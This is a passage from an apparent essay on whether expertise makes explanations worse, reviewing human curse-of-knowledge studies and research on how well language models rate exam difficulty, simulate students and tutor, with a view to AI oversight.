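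The experienced teachers overestimated by about 6 percentage points on the ordinary tasks and were almost exactly right on the redesigned ones. There were only 13 of them, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Both groups underestimated the benefit of the redesign, and their estimates correlated much more closely with their own sense of effort than with pupils' results. Nicchiotti and Spagnolo (2025) also caution that experience does not always let teachers predict how pupils will do.

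The failure to foresee the redesign's benefit is the most direct link in these studies between misjudgment and explanation, because a teacher who doesn't expect a labelled diagram to help has little reason to draw one. But Hellmann and Nückles asked for estimates rather than explanations, and a teacher might label the diagram out of habit.

### What beginners learn from experts and from other beginners

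Two years later, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) studied teaching itself in *Bothered by abstraction*. In a first study, they compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave to novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones.

In a second study, novices taught by beginners performed better on the task the instructions covered than those taught by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But the novices taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

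Two invented instructions show how both results can hold. A beginner might write "push the red wire into the third hole", while an expert might write "complete the circuit between the battery and the switch". The beginner's instruction is easy to follow but doesn't help with other circuits. The expert's is harder for a reader who doesn't know what completing a circuit involves, but a reader who works that out can use it on other circuits.

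Readers can fail to understand abstract writing even when they know every word. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reprints a passage that psychologists wrote in 1972 to show this. It describes a procedure in sentences such as "First you arrange things into different groups", and most readers can recall little of it afterwards. Those told beforehand that it is about doing laundry remember the main steps in order. The writer needs to add only the word "laundry", but someone who already has laundry in mind may not notice that the word is missing.

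The wiring experiment is the best evidence that experts' explanations can be worse, but it only partly supports the premise because it doesn't show that misjudging what listeners know is the cause. Hinds and colleagues attribute the experts' difficulty to how experts organise their knowledge, especially how abstract it is. An expert who thinks in terms of circuits may explain in terms of circuits even with an accurate idea of what the listener knows.

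It also shows that how good an explanation is depends on the outcome being measured. An overseer who must decide whether one answer is right is roughly like the novice wiring the circuit at hand and would do better with the concrete explanation, while an overseer who will review hundreds of similar answers might do better with the expert's explanation.

Much larger experiments found that advice from the best performers was neither more nor less helpful than advice from others. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) report a series of studies with 8,693 participants, in which adults played a game after receiving advice from people who had played it before. *Experts don't always give better advice*, in The Brighter Side of News, mentions tasks ranging from word puzzles to throwing darts.

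Humintell's *Do the Best Performers Give the Best Advice?* (2022) describes a study in which most of about 1,000 players of a game called Word Scramble thought that being good at the game went with being good at helping others play. People who received advice also believed that the best performers' advice had helped them more, even though nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best performers had written more advice, and recipients apparently mistook the greater quantity for better quality.

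The best performers gave more advice, but its total benefit was the same, so each piece helped less on average. In ScienceBlog's *Experts don't always give better advice*, the researchers suggest that top performers may not be good at communicating what they know, and that a long list of advice may contain more than anyone can act on.

The result may understate both the benefits and the drawbacks of learning from experts. The British Psychological Society points out that the researchers tested Word Scramble players only in the short term, and that people with more time to absorb a long list of good suggestions might have gained from it. The wiring experiment makes this more plausible, because the experts' advantage there appeared only when the novices moved on to something new. The "best performers" were also only the better players among ordinary adults. Being good at a word game doesn't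 require ten years of learning concepts that other people lack, so these experiments were unlikely to reveal an expert blind spot.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

An expert may judge a beginner perfectly and still have trouble explaining, because much of what experts do is automatic. Larrick and Feiler describe a learner driver who follows explicit instructions, such as checking the blind spot before changing lanes, and has to concentrate on each one. After thousands of hours, the driver does this without thinking and loses track of the separate steps. Psychologists call such knowledge tacit.

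Larrick and Feiler report that people who build computer models of expert judgment have to combine several techniques to get knowledge out of experts, because experts' descriptions of their strategies are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Nathan and colleagues cite studies in which people think aloud as they work. Novices proceed step by step and can report the steps, whereas experts have less access to what they did, apparently because automatic steps leave less of a trace in memory.

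In a study of skin disease, doctors diagnosed conditions from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list before looking at the photograph. Experienced doctors were less accurate when they used the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way. A list of features is a good explanation for a trainee, but it doesn't describe how an experienced dermatologist reaches a diagnosis. An honest account of that, such as "I looked at it and it was eczema", would teach the trainee nothing.

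Telling the dermatologist more about the trainee won't fix this. Someone else may have to watch the expert work and break the skill into steps, or the expert may have to learn to do that as a separate skill. Larrick and Feiler call teaching "itself a form of expertise".

But they also report that experts who do think aloud usually consider better evidence than novices, see more of a problem's underlying structure, and explain it more coherently. A physics novice asked about a block sliding down a slope tends to talk about the slope, while an expert talks about the principle that solves the problem, such as the conservation of momentum. A novice who hasn't noticed the principle can't explain it, even though an expert may leave out steps when explaining it.

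### Knowing a subject and knowing how to teach it

In the 1980s the education researcher Lee Shulman coined the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for something that good teachers have and mere experts may lack, which is knowledge of how to present a particular subject so that learners can grasp it, including which ideas they tend to misunderstand. In algebra, it would include knowing that many pupils will solve the problem of Ted's wages by working backwards. According to Lo's summary of Shulman's theory, teachers must still understand the material themselves before they can transform it for others.

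A 1990 study by Pamela Grossman compared six English teachers who all knew literature well, three of whom had also trained as teachers. Nathan and colleagues describe how the six picked books for an imaginary ninth-grade class. The trained teachers took 78% of their choices from fiction for adolescents, while the untrained ones took 72% from the literary canon. Grossman writes that the untrained teachers expected pupils to be "as knowledgeable and as interested in literature as they remembered themselves being". Six teachers is a very small sample, and a list of books doesn't measure what a class learns. But both groups knew literature well, so that knowledge cannot by itself have produced the mismatch between books and pupils.

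A larger study, published in 2005 by Heather Hill, Brian Rowan and Deborah Ball, followed the progress of first- and third-graders in American schools and tested their teachers on the mathematics used in teaching. Teachers had to judge, for example, whether a pupil's unusual method of multiplying would work for any numbers. Pupils learned more from teachers who scored higher, after allowing for other differences between pupils and between teachers. The effect was modest, with each standard deviation in a teacher's score associated with an extra half to two-thirds of a month of progress over the year. In first grade, the difference came mainly from the lowest-scoring fifth of teachers, whose pupils learned less. Above that level, more knowledge made little difference.

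That test mixed knowledge of mathematics with knowledge of teaching it. Jürgen Baumert, Mareike Kunter and colleagues separated the two in a 2010 study that followed a representative sample of German tenth-grade classes for a year. They tested the teachers' knowledge of mathematics and their pedagogical content knowledge, for instance whether they could think of several ways to solve a task and recognise pupils' typical errors. Pedagogical content knowledge had a substantial positive effect on pupils' progress, and mathematical knowledge predicted that progress less well. However, the two kinds of knowledge were closely related, and teachers who were weak in mathematics were less likely to have strong pedagogical content knowledge.

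Neither study supports the idea that knowing more mathematics makes teachers worse. Both are observational, so knowledgeable teachers may have differed in other ways that helped their pupils. They also measure a year of lessons, in which pupils ask questions and teachers mark homework and see what pupils got wrong. A teacher who misjudges the class at first has many chances to correct the mistake, far more than the experts in the wiring experiment had.

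Science lessons provide direct evidence that teachers teach better when they judge learners accurately. Tullis and Feder cite a 2013 study by Philip Sadler and colleagues, who gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 middle-school science teachers and their pupils, and also asked the teachers to predict the pupils' most common wrong answer to each question. When a question had one very popular wrong answer, pupils learned much more from teachers who could identify it than from teachers who knew only the right answer. On the other questions, pupils did better as long as their teacher knew the right answer.

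This supports part of the second premise, since misjudging what learners believe does seem to make teaching less effective, at least where learners start with a firm misconception. But the same study found that teachers also needed to know the science, so it does not show that experts teach worse overall. Someone can also have both subject knowledge and insight into learners. One of Lo's trainees, who scored among the highest on the algebra test, still ranked the problems much as pupils experience them.

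In humans, the effect of expertise depends on the outcome measured. Experts' instructions worked worse in the wiring experiment when novices did the task that had just been explained, but better when novices faced a new task. In the games, the best performers' advice was no more helpful than other players' advice. Over a school year, pupils learn more from teachers who know more, although the gain may level off once a teacher has mastered the material.

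A middle level of expertise might be best for one-off instructions. Hinds's intermediate users made the most accurate predictions, and the middle-school teachers ranked problems better than colleagues with more mathematics. But both results concern judgments about learners, and the wiring experiment compared only beginners with experts. Finding which level produces the most useful explanations would take an experiment in which people at many skill levels teach the same task.

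## Whether language models misjudge what weaker readers know

Evidence about human experts matters for AI oversight only if something similar happens in AI systems, which is the third premise. Some of the causes psychologists propose for the curse of knowledge in people cannot operate in a language model. Others might, and they would lead to different results.

### Which human causes a language model could share

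Matuschak's explanation, that experts forget what it was like to be a beginner, applies least well to language models, because they have no such memory to lose. If forgetting were the main cause of the curse, models should show little of it.

A model's training data includes text by and for beginners, such as questions from homework forums and textbook warnings about common mistakes. This text covers much of what Shulman meant by pedagogical content knowledge. It should help a model tell which questions learners find hard, and more capable models should do this better because they learn more from the same text. But the text describes common mistakes, such as adding the denominators of fractions, far more often than it records what share of 14-year-olds get a particular question wrong.

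Users can also tell a model who the reader is. Telling people to take another person's perspective does little to improve their predictions about that person, but giving them facts about the person does help. If models are similar, asking one to imagine a weak student should help less than showing it how real students did.

The feeling of ease is the human cause of the curse of knowledge most likely to carry over to language models, since a model's difficulty ratings might depend on how readily it produces the answer. If so, its ratings should follow its own successes and failures, and it should overestimate readers more as it becomes more capable. Tullis and Feder's account instead implies that if a model answers nearly everything correctly, it should rank questions poorly until someone gives it information about the audience, because its own success no longer separates hard questions from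 easy ones.

### What happened when models rated exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025) had 21 language models rate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions. They came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and math sections of the SAT, an American college admission test. Real test-takers had already answered the questions, including more than 300 medical students for each medical question. The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated it on a numerical scale for the medical and Cambridge exams, or as easy, medium or hard for the SAT.

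Li and colleagues scored the ratings with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the model and the students put the questions in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. For example, if four questions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by students' results and 3, 1, 2, 4 by a model's ratings, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Because the score depends only on order, it measures resolution but not calibration.

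| Model | Questions answered correctly | Medical | Cambridge | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| All 21 models | 82% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

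Over most of the range that Li and colleagues tested, models that solve more questions are also better judges of which ones students find hard. The correlation between a model's difficulty ratings and students' results averages 0.14 for the six models that answered fewer than 75% of the questions correctly, 0.31 for the six between 75% and 90%, and 0.37 for the nine above 90%. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between how many questions a model solves and how well it rates their difficulty comes to about 0.86. Li and colleagues conclude that high performance often gets in the way of estimating difficulty, but their figures support a weaker claim.

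The improvement stops near the top, where the same correlation is only about 0.18 among the nine best solvers. GPT-5, the best solver, rated questions less accurately than GPT-4.1. But it rated the medical questions better than any other model did, while on SAT mathematics it beat only the two Llama 2 models. A poor result in one subject is weak evidence that ability harms judgment.

The results also count against the feeling of ease as the cause of the poor rankings. Li and colleagues checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. If one takes a question that a model failed and another that it solved, chance alone would make the failed one the higher-rated half the time. The average model managed 56% and GPT-5 67%. Tullis and Feder's students relied too much on their own success, whereas these models' ratings had little to do with theirs.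 (The check is less informative for the strongest models, which made few mistakes.)

The models' own success would also have been a weak guide to what students find hard. Li and colleagues ranked the questions by how hard the 21 models collectively found them and compared that ranking with the students'. The correlations were 0.13 for the medical questions, 0.31 for Cambridge, 0.30 for SAT verbal and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. GPT-4.1's ratings matched the students' ranking better than this on every exam, so they must draw on something besides what models find hard, perhaps text about learners.

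On average, the models rated questions as easier than students found them. The questions varied widely in how hard they were for students, but the more advanced models bunched their ratings towards the easy end. This looks like the human curse of knowledge, though the experiment lacks the uninformed comparison group that researchers used to identify the curse in people. Li and colleagues showed every model the correct answer, so their results cannot separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of being able to work it out.

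Asking the models to play weak students did not make them answer like weak students. When told "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency," GPT-5 still answered 91.4% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, compared with 92.4% without the instruction. GPT-4.1's score on the verbal questions rose from 88.8% to 91.5% when it was told that its English was weak. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of the curse of knowledge, since the models could not set aside answers they already had.

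That interpretation is open to doubt, because imitating a weak student is different from predicting one. A mathematics professor might know which exam questions a struggling 16-year-old would miss and still find it hard to sit the exam convincingly as that student. The instruction also asked for an answer "step by step", and developers train models to answer correctly, so a model could follow that training even if it could predict weak students' mistakes accurately.

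Role-play was more useful for ratings, at least when they were averaged. Li and colleagues had every model rate each question four times, once with no role and once each as a weak, an average and a strong student. A single role helped some models and hurt others. Averaging all four ratings raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation of students.

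### How teachers compare

The models' correlation of 0.28 and the higher correlations found for teachers measure different skills. A 2012 meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found a mean correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments of their pupils' achievement and the pupils' test scores. Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* defines this accuracy as a correlation across pupils, so it shows how well teachers can tell their stronger pupils from their weaker ones, usually after teaching them for months. The models were ranking questions, for a population about which they had no data.

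A fairer benchmark is how well people rank questions by difficulty. Li and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings of exam questions also agree only weakly with measured difficulty. In the trivia experiments, students who had learned the answers reached a correlation of about 0.5, close to GPT-4.1's 0.44, though the trivia questions were probably easier to rank because they varied so much in difficulty. Middle-school teachers who ranked types of algebra problem reached 0.73, but high-school teachers scored 0. The better models therefore seem to judge relative difficulty about as well as many informed people, though neither group does it very well.

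### Newer models

More recent models rank questions by difficulty tolerably well but greatly overestimate how well students will do. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. Based on students' results, 35% of the questions were easy and 30% were hard. The study extends the work of Li and colleagues rather than independently confirming it, because the two research teams overlap and their questions apparently do too.

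| Model | Questions labelled easy (true share 35%) | Hard questions labelled hard | Rank correlation with true difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32% | 23% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 5% | 0.40 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo used the label "easy" about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong questions. GPT-5.4 called almost everything easy, but the few distinctions it made were accurate enough to give it a better rank correlation. As with the trivia questions, better calibration did not mean better resolution. With only three labels, however, poor calibration can lower measured resolution, because a model that calls nearly everything easy cannot show which of those questions it would rank as harder. Some of the apparent decline in ranking from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore come from excessive optimism.

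The models could also have misunderstood the label rather than the students, by taking "easy" to mean easy for an educated adult. Examples should correct that misunderstanding, but GPT-5's rank correlation did not improve when Wang and colleagues showed it three questions with their true labels. Asking it to respond as a weak student worked better. On a larger set of 1,338 questions, that instruction raised its correlation from 0.38 to 0.50 and led it to label some questions hard, which it had almost never done before. People show the reverse pattern. The result also suggests that GPT-5 had useful information about weaker students that it did not use without the instruction.

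More reasoning made GPT-5's judgments worse. Their correlation was 0.52 at the lowest of four reasoning-effort settings and between 0.46 and 0.47 at the other three. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the correlation for all three models tested, such as from 0.24 to 0.15 for GPT-4o. A model has the same knowledge at every setting, so greater knowledge cannot explain the difference. Perhaps a question looks easier once the model has written out a clean solution.

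In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best estimates of difficulty came from ConvBERT, a small language model they trained on about 1,000 questions labelled with their true difficulty. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with true difficulty, although it is far less capable than GPT-5. Information about the audience helped more than general ability, as Tullis and Feder's account would predict. But GPT-4.1 came close to the same score without that training, so a general model can evidently pick up much of this information from ordinary text.

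Models do far worse at predicting how strong and weak students will differ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 models which reading questions best separate the two groups. This is closer to what an explainer must know, since the steps that only weaker readers can't follow are the ones that need spelling out for them. Among questions for students at the same level of English, the typical correlation between the models' predictions and real results was 0.01. The best of 168 combinations of model and instruction reached 0.17, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.10 when it wasn't assigned a role. Labelled examples helped the models give numbers in the right range, but didn't help them rank the questions. The test is demanding, and without human predictions for the same questions it is hard to say whether the models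 are unusually bad at it.

### Imitating students and their misconceptions

Developers of teaching software want models that can imitate students, so that teachers and AI tutors can practise on them. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises a problem that researchers call the competence paradox: when a broadly capable model is told to play a student who knows only part of the subject, its habits of reasoning and helpfulness override that description.

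A pupil with a real misconception may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and find that 182 − 125 = 63. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models wrong answers of this kind, asked them to play the student, and then supplied one of three types of feedback. Targeted feedback dealt with the actual error, misaligned feedback with a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A student who holds a misconception should mostly give it up only when the feedback addresses it. Do and colleagues measured this with a score:

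SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A perfectly selective student would score 1, and one who ignored the content of the feedback would score 0.

On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases and scored about 0.02. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B switched in 73%, 68% and 59% of cases and scored 0.09. The highest score for any model with any prompt was 0.14, and models that were better at solving problems tended to score lower. Several of the stronger models could coherently explain the mistaken reasoning, but they abandoned it as soon as a teacher objected.

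The test was harsh in that the models saw only the wrong answer and had to infer the misconception they were supposed to hold. The scores also need a comparison with real pupils, some of whom would find their own mistake if a teacher just told them to try again.

Training largely removes the problem. Do and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of pupils who changed their minds only for the right reason, and its score on arithmetic rose by 0.56. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can learn a specific error, such as expanding b(cx + d) to bcx + d, and still reason correctly where the error doesn't apply. The training data must include some correct examples for this to work, but 25% can be enough. One model could learn ten misconceptions at once without becoming worse at solving problems. A capable model can therefore reproduce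 a beginner's errors, so the failure more likely comes from ordinary training, which rewards correct answers, than from high ability itself.

Large groups of simulated students can also predict difficulty well. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested this on 631 mathematics questions from an American national assessment. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the estimates barely correlated with the real results (between −0.14 and 0.14). They then had models answer each question as a class of 300 pupils whose skills ranged from "below basic" to "advanced", using the assessment's descriptions of those levels. With this method, three of Google's Gemma models combined reached correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

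Acquaye and colleagues stress that models with weaker mathematics produced better simulations, but this pattern may reflect the model family more than ability. Gemma models, which solved between 56% and 83% of the questions, generally produced better simulations than Llama and Qwen models that solved more than 90%. However, Llama 3 8B solved 81% and gave the worst simulations among the main results, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.44, while Qwen3-4B solved 93% and reached about 0.6. Within the Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was among the best at both solving and simulating.

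The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of the questions, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. In Sadler's study of science teachers, a teacher's knowledge of the most common wrong answer did the most to help pupils overcome a misconception. An explainer that can predict which questions are hard, but not why, may add detail in the wrong place.

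### From rating difficulty to writing an explanation

All of these studies concern ratings or imitation, whereas explaining means choosing which terms to define and which steps to spell out. A model might make those choices well by following the pattern of good textbooks, even if it would rate every exercise in them as easy. It might also rate difficulty accurately but still write as if the reader knew everything.

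Zhang found a gap of this second kind in the role-playing experiments. Zhang paired each scene with another that differed only in the hidden fact, so that lucky guesses could be subtracted. Ten of 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download) correctly stated, in at least 87% of scenes, that a character could not understand the language being spoken. When the 11 models then spoke as that character, they used what had been said at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. The rate was just as high in scenes where a model had correctly stated that the character could not understand.

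In two model families, the larger models did this more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate rose from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points in one with 9 billion. But five of six proprietary models from leading companies rarely did it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below one point. Greater capability therefore does not make the failure inevitable. However, two of the six proprietary models did it more often when Zhang changed the layout of the instructions.

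Zhang suggests that the models may be following habits of fiction writing, a cause with no counterpart in the human experiments. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader, so a model that continues a scene in the usual way will tend to reveal what the character could not have understood. Models made to write the line as the scene's author revealed this nearly as often as models playing the character. If writing habits are the cause, they might help an explainer as easily as harm it, because textbooks and tutorials have conventions for addressing beginners.

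The most effective remedy was removing the hidden fact from the model's input, which reduced the rate to zero. An explainer can't use that remedy because it needs the knowledge to explain. Only weaker readers' performance can show whether a model writes well for them.

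## Whether better problem solvers among AI systems explain better

Researchers who want to use language models as tutors have compared how well different models explain, and several have also measured how well the same models solve problems. Their results can show two patterns that are easy to confuse. Explanation can lag behind problem solving, meaning that models improve more slowly at explaining than at solving, or it can get worse, meaning that better problem solvers write explanations that are less useful to the same reader.

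The strong form of the argument holds that systems explain poorly because they are capable, so it predicts that explanations will worsen as capability grows. A milder problem is lagging, in which explanations don't keep up with problem solving. An overseer who switched to a more capable model would get explanations at least as good as before on the same problems, but might still struggle to follow it on harder ones. The tutoring studies show lagging in some cases and steady improvement in others. Most apparent cases of worsening involve models trained narrowly for mathematics or code.

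Telling the patterns apart requires comparing models of different ability. One model's high solving score and low explanation score don't establish either pattern. If a model gets 95% of answers right but writes clearly only 78% of the time, the graders may have set a higher bar for clarity than for correctness.

### Ratings by people

Those two percentages are roughly the scores of Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested it and three other models in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, using questions from Nepal's science and mathematics textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum gave each response a pass or fail on seven criteria. To pass on clarity, a response had to be free of jargon, logically organised and suitable for the pupil's grade.

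| Model | Correct solution | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Acharya and colleagues call the gap between the columns the "Expert's Curse" and compare the models to experts who have forgotten what it is like not to know. At least about 18% of Kimi K2's responses were correct but unclear, even assuming that every response with a wrong solution was also unclear. But Kimi K2 was both the weakest solver of the four and the least clear, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models explained worse as they got better at solving problems. The other three were almost tied on clarity, so any trend across the models depends on Kimi K2 alone.

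The curse of knowledge should do more harm in the lower grades, because younger pupils are further from the model's level. In mathematics, the average score over all seven criteria was lowest for grade 5, at 0.899, compared with 0.965 for grade 9. However, one criterion was whether examples suited pupils in Nepal, and Kimi K2 failed it in 39% of its grade 5 mathematics responses. Science scores were similar in the two grades, at 0.964 in grade 5 and 0.969 in grade 9.

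*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared seven models with human tutors. An expert tutor and all the models replied to the same mistakes by pupils in 296 conversations, and novice tutors replied in 76 of them. Human annotators had judged whether each reply recognised the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made clear what the pupil should do next.

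Larger models generally got higher ratings, and the best came close to the expert. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, got ratings about as low as the novices' ratings. The main exception to the size trend was Mistral 7B, which did well on all four criteria, as did Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than fifty times its size. Size is only a rough proxy for problem-solving ability, which Abdulsalam and Aroyehun did not measure.

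All seven models wrote longer replies than the expert, and their replies scored worse on a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. Neither reply length nor readability was detectably related to the ratings. The harder prose may have done no harm, or adults who can already do the mathematics may not have noticed prose that would have confused a ten-year-old. Human raters know more than the learner, so they may overestimate how much a learner would understand, as the students in the psychology experiments did.

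The International Linguistics Olympiad offers a rare case of judges marking people and AI systems on the same scale. Secondary-school contestants receive a small sample of an unfamiliar language, work out its rules, and use them to translate new words or sentences. They must also explain the rules using only concepts taught at school. For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues gave that year's unpublished problems to a range of AI systems. Members of the olympiad's jury then marked five of the systems on both their answers and their explanations. A separate automatic score covered only the answers.

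| System | Answers only (automatic) | Answers and explanations (jury) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Top entry in a contest for small systems | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Eleventh entry in the same contest | 14.6 | 2.5 |

Claude's mark would have won a gold medal and Gemini's a silver. The automatic score and the jury's score put the systems in the same order, but the strongest solvers did better when explanations counted, while the others did much worse. Some of that difference arises because the automatic score gives partial credit for wrong answers that resemble the right one. The jury also awards explanation points for stating the correct rule, which a system can do only if it has found the rule. The five systems range from medal level to the bottom 5% of contestants, so they would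 rank the same way on almost any two related skills.

The jurors' comments are more informative about explanation than their marks. The weaker systems invented words and sounds that were not in the problem, or wrote explanations that made no sense. Claude and Gemini had subtler faults. They used terms well beyond school grammar, such as "iambic feet" and "durative aspect", sometimes inconsistently. Their explanations were longer than the contestants', and they tended to treat each question separately, where a good contestant would give one compact set of rules.

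The strongest systems explained far better than the weak ones, but their explanations were harder to follow than those of people with similar scores. Their technical terms resemble the abstract language of the human experts who wrote wiring instructions. Some of the repetition and inconsistency came from the test itself, because Sánchez and colleagues asked for a separate explanation for each question. On one problem, Gemini wrongly explained how a language forms its colour words when answering the earlier questions, but explained it correctly when answering a later question directly about it.

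### Ratings by other models

In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for a trade-off between solving and teaching. They gave eight models mathematics word problems to solve. They also showed each model a conversation with a pupil who had made a mistake, and asked for the teacher's next reply. A small grader model compared that reply with a human teacher's. The teaching score is the share of cases in which the grader preferred the model's reply.

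| Model | Problems solved | Teaching score | Teaching score with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (for teaching) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| ScienceTutor 7B (for teaching) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| SocraticLM 7B (for teaching) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
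| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (for mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between solving and teaching (without the detailed instructions) is about −0.06, which is close to zero. Leaving out Qwen2.5-Math raises it to 0.33. Teaching clearly lagged behind solving in the three Llama models, where the share of problems solved rose from 60% to 91% while teaching scores hardly moved. LearnLM, which Google adapted for education, solved the most problems and tied for the highest teaching score.

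The trade-off is clearest in SocraticLM, which other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-Math to tutor. The training raised the model's teaching score from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered the share of problems it solved from 88% to 73%. This is a better comparison than most because one model is a modified version of the other. However, it shows only that training a small model for one job can make it worse at another, which happens with many pairs of skills, and not that being good at mathematics makes a model teach badly. LearnLM suggests that developers can train a model to do both well.

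Instructions also matter a great deal. The basic prompt only asked the model to reply as an experienced teacher, in a useful and caring way. When a more detailed prompt asked for guiding questions and warned against overwhelming the pupil, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, the highest of any model, while Qwen2.5-Math barely improved. Much of GPT-4o's earlier weakness therefore came from the prompt rather than from a lack of teaching ability.

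The teaching score is also awkward to use as a measure for oversight. Macina and colleagues trained the grader to give higher scores to questions and hints, and lower scores to replies that contained part of the solution. This suits a pupil who needs practice, but an overseer has to see a solution to check it. A model that wrote out complete, well-explained solutions could score close to zero.

In *CSTutorBench*, Lane and Kageler (2026) report a similar failure in a model trained for programming. They tested 11 models on 17 situations in which a middle-school pupil programs a virtual robot by dragging blocks together on a screen. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply on eight criteria, and a person reviewed the scores. The programming model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 52%. Two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, and one of them was less than a third the size of Qwen3-Coder.

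Lane and Kageler connect this to an old lesson from educational software, that adding a tutor to an expert system does not produce good teaching. But Qwen3-Coder was not an expert on this task, scoring 53% for accuracy about how the blocks and sensors worked, compared with 85% and 82% for the general-purpose models. Block-based programs are rare in the code that models learn from, so skill at ordinary programming may not have helped much. Qwen3-Coder's replies were also too long and badly formatted for a child, which suggests that it had learned to write for professional programmers.

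Across all 11 models, the more accurate ones also tended to score higher for telling pupils what to look at or try next, with a correlation of about 0.85. The graders judged both from the same replies, so this isn't an independent test of solving ability, but it gives no sign that more knowledgeable models explain worse.

One model's low score again shows how a rule against revealing answers can affect the results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 74% for giving pupils a useful next step, but only 6% for hinting at a solution without giving it away, because it kept solving the problem for them. Longer instructions on how to tutor improved the scores of ten of the 11 models, all but Qwen3-Coder, by an average of 11 percentage points. Lane and Kageler wrote these instructions after seeing how the models had failed, and tested them on the same 17 questions, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

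*Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows the sharpest contrast between solving problems and explaining them. The researchers asked ten models that can read images to write short tutorials on about 2,000 school science questions. GPT-4o, playing a pupil, rated the tutorials from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and logical order. CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly, but its tutorials averaged 2.30. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and averaged 4.88, while the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 82% correctly and averaged 4.71.

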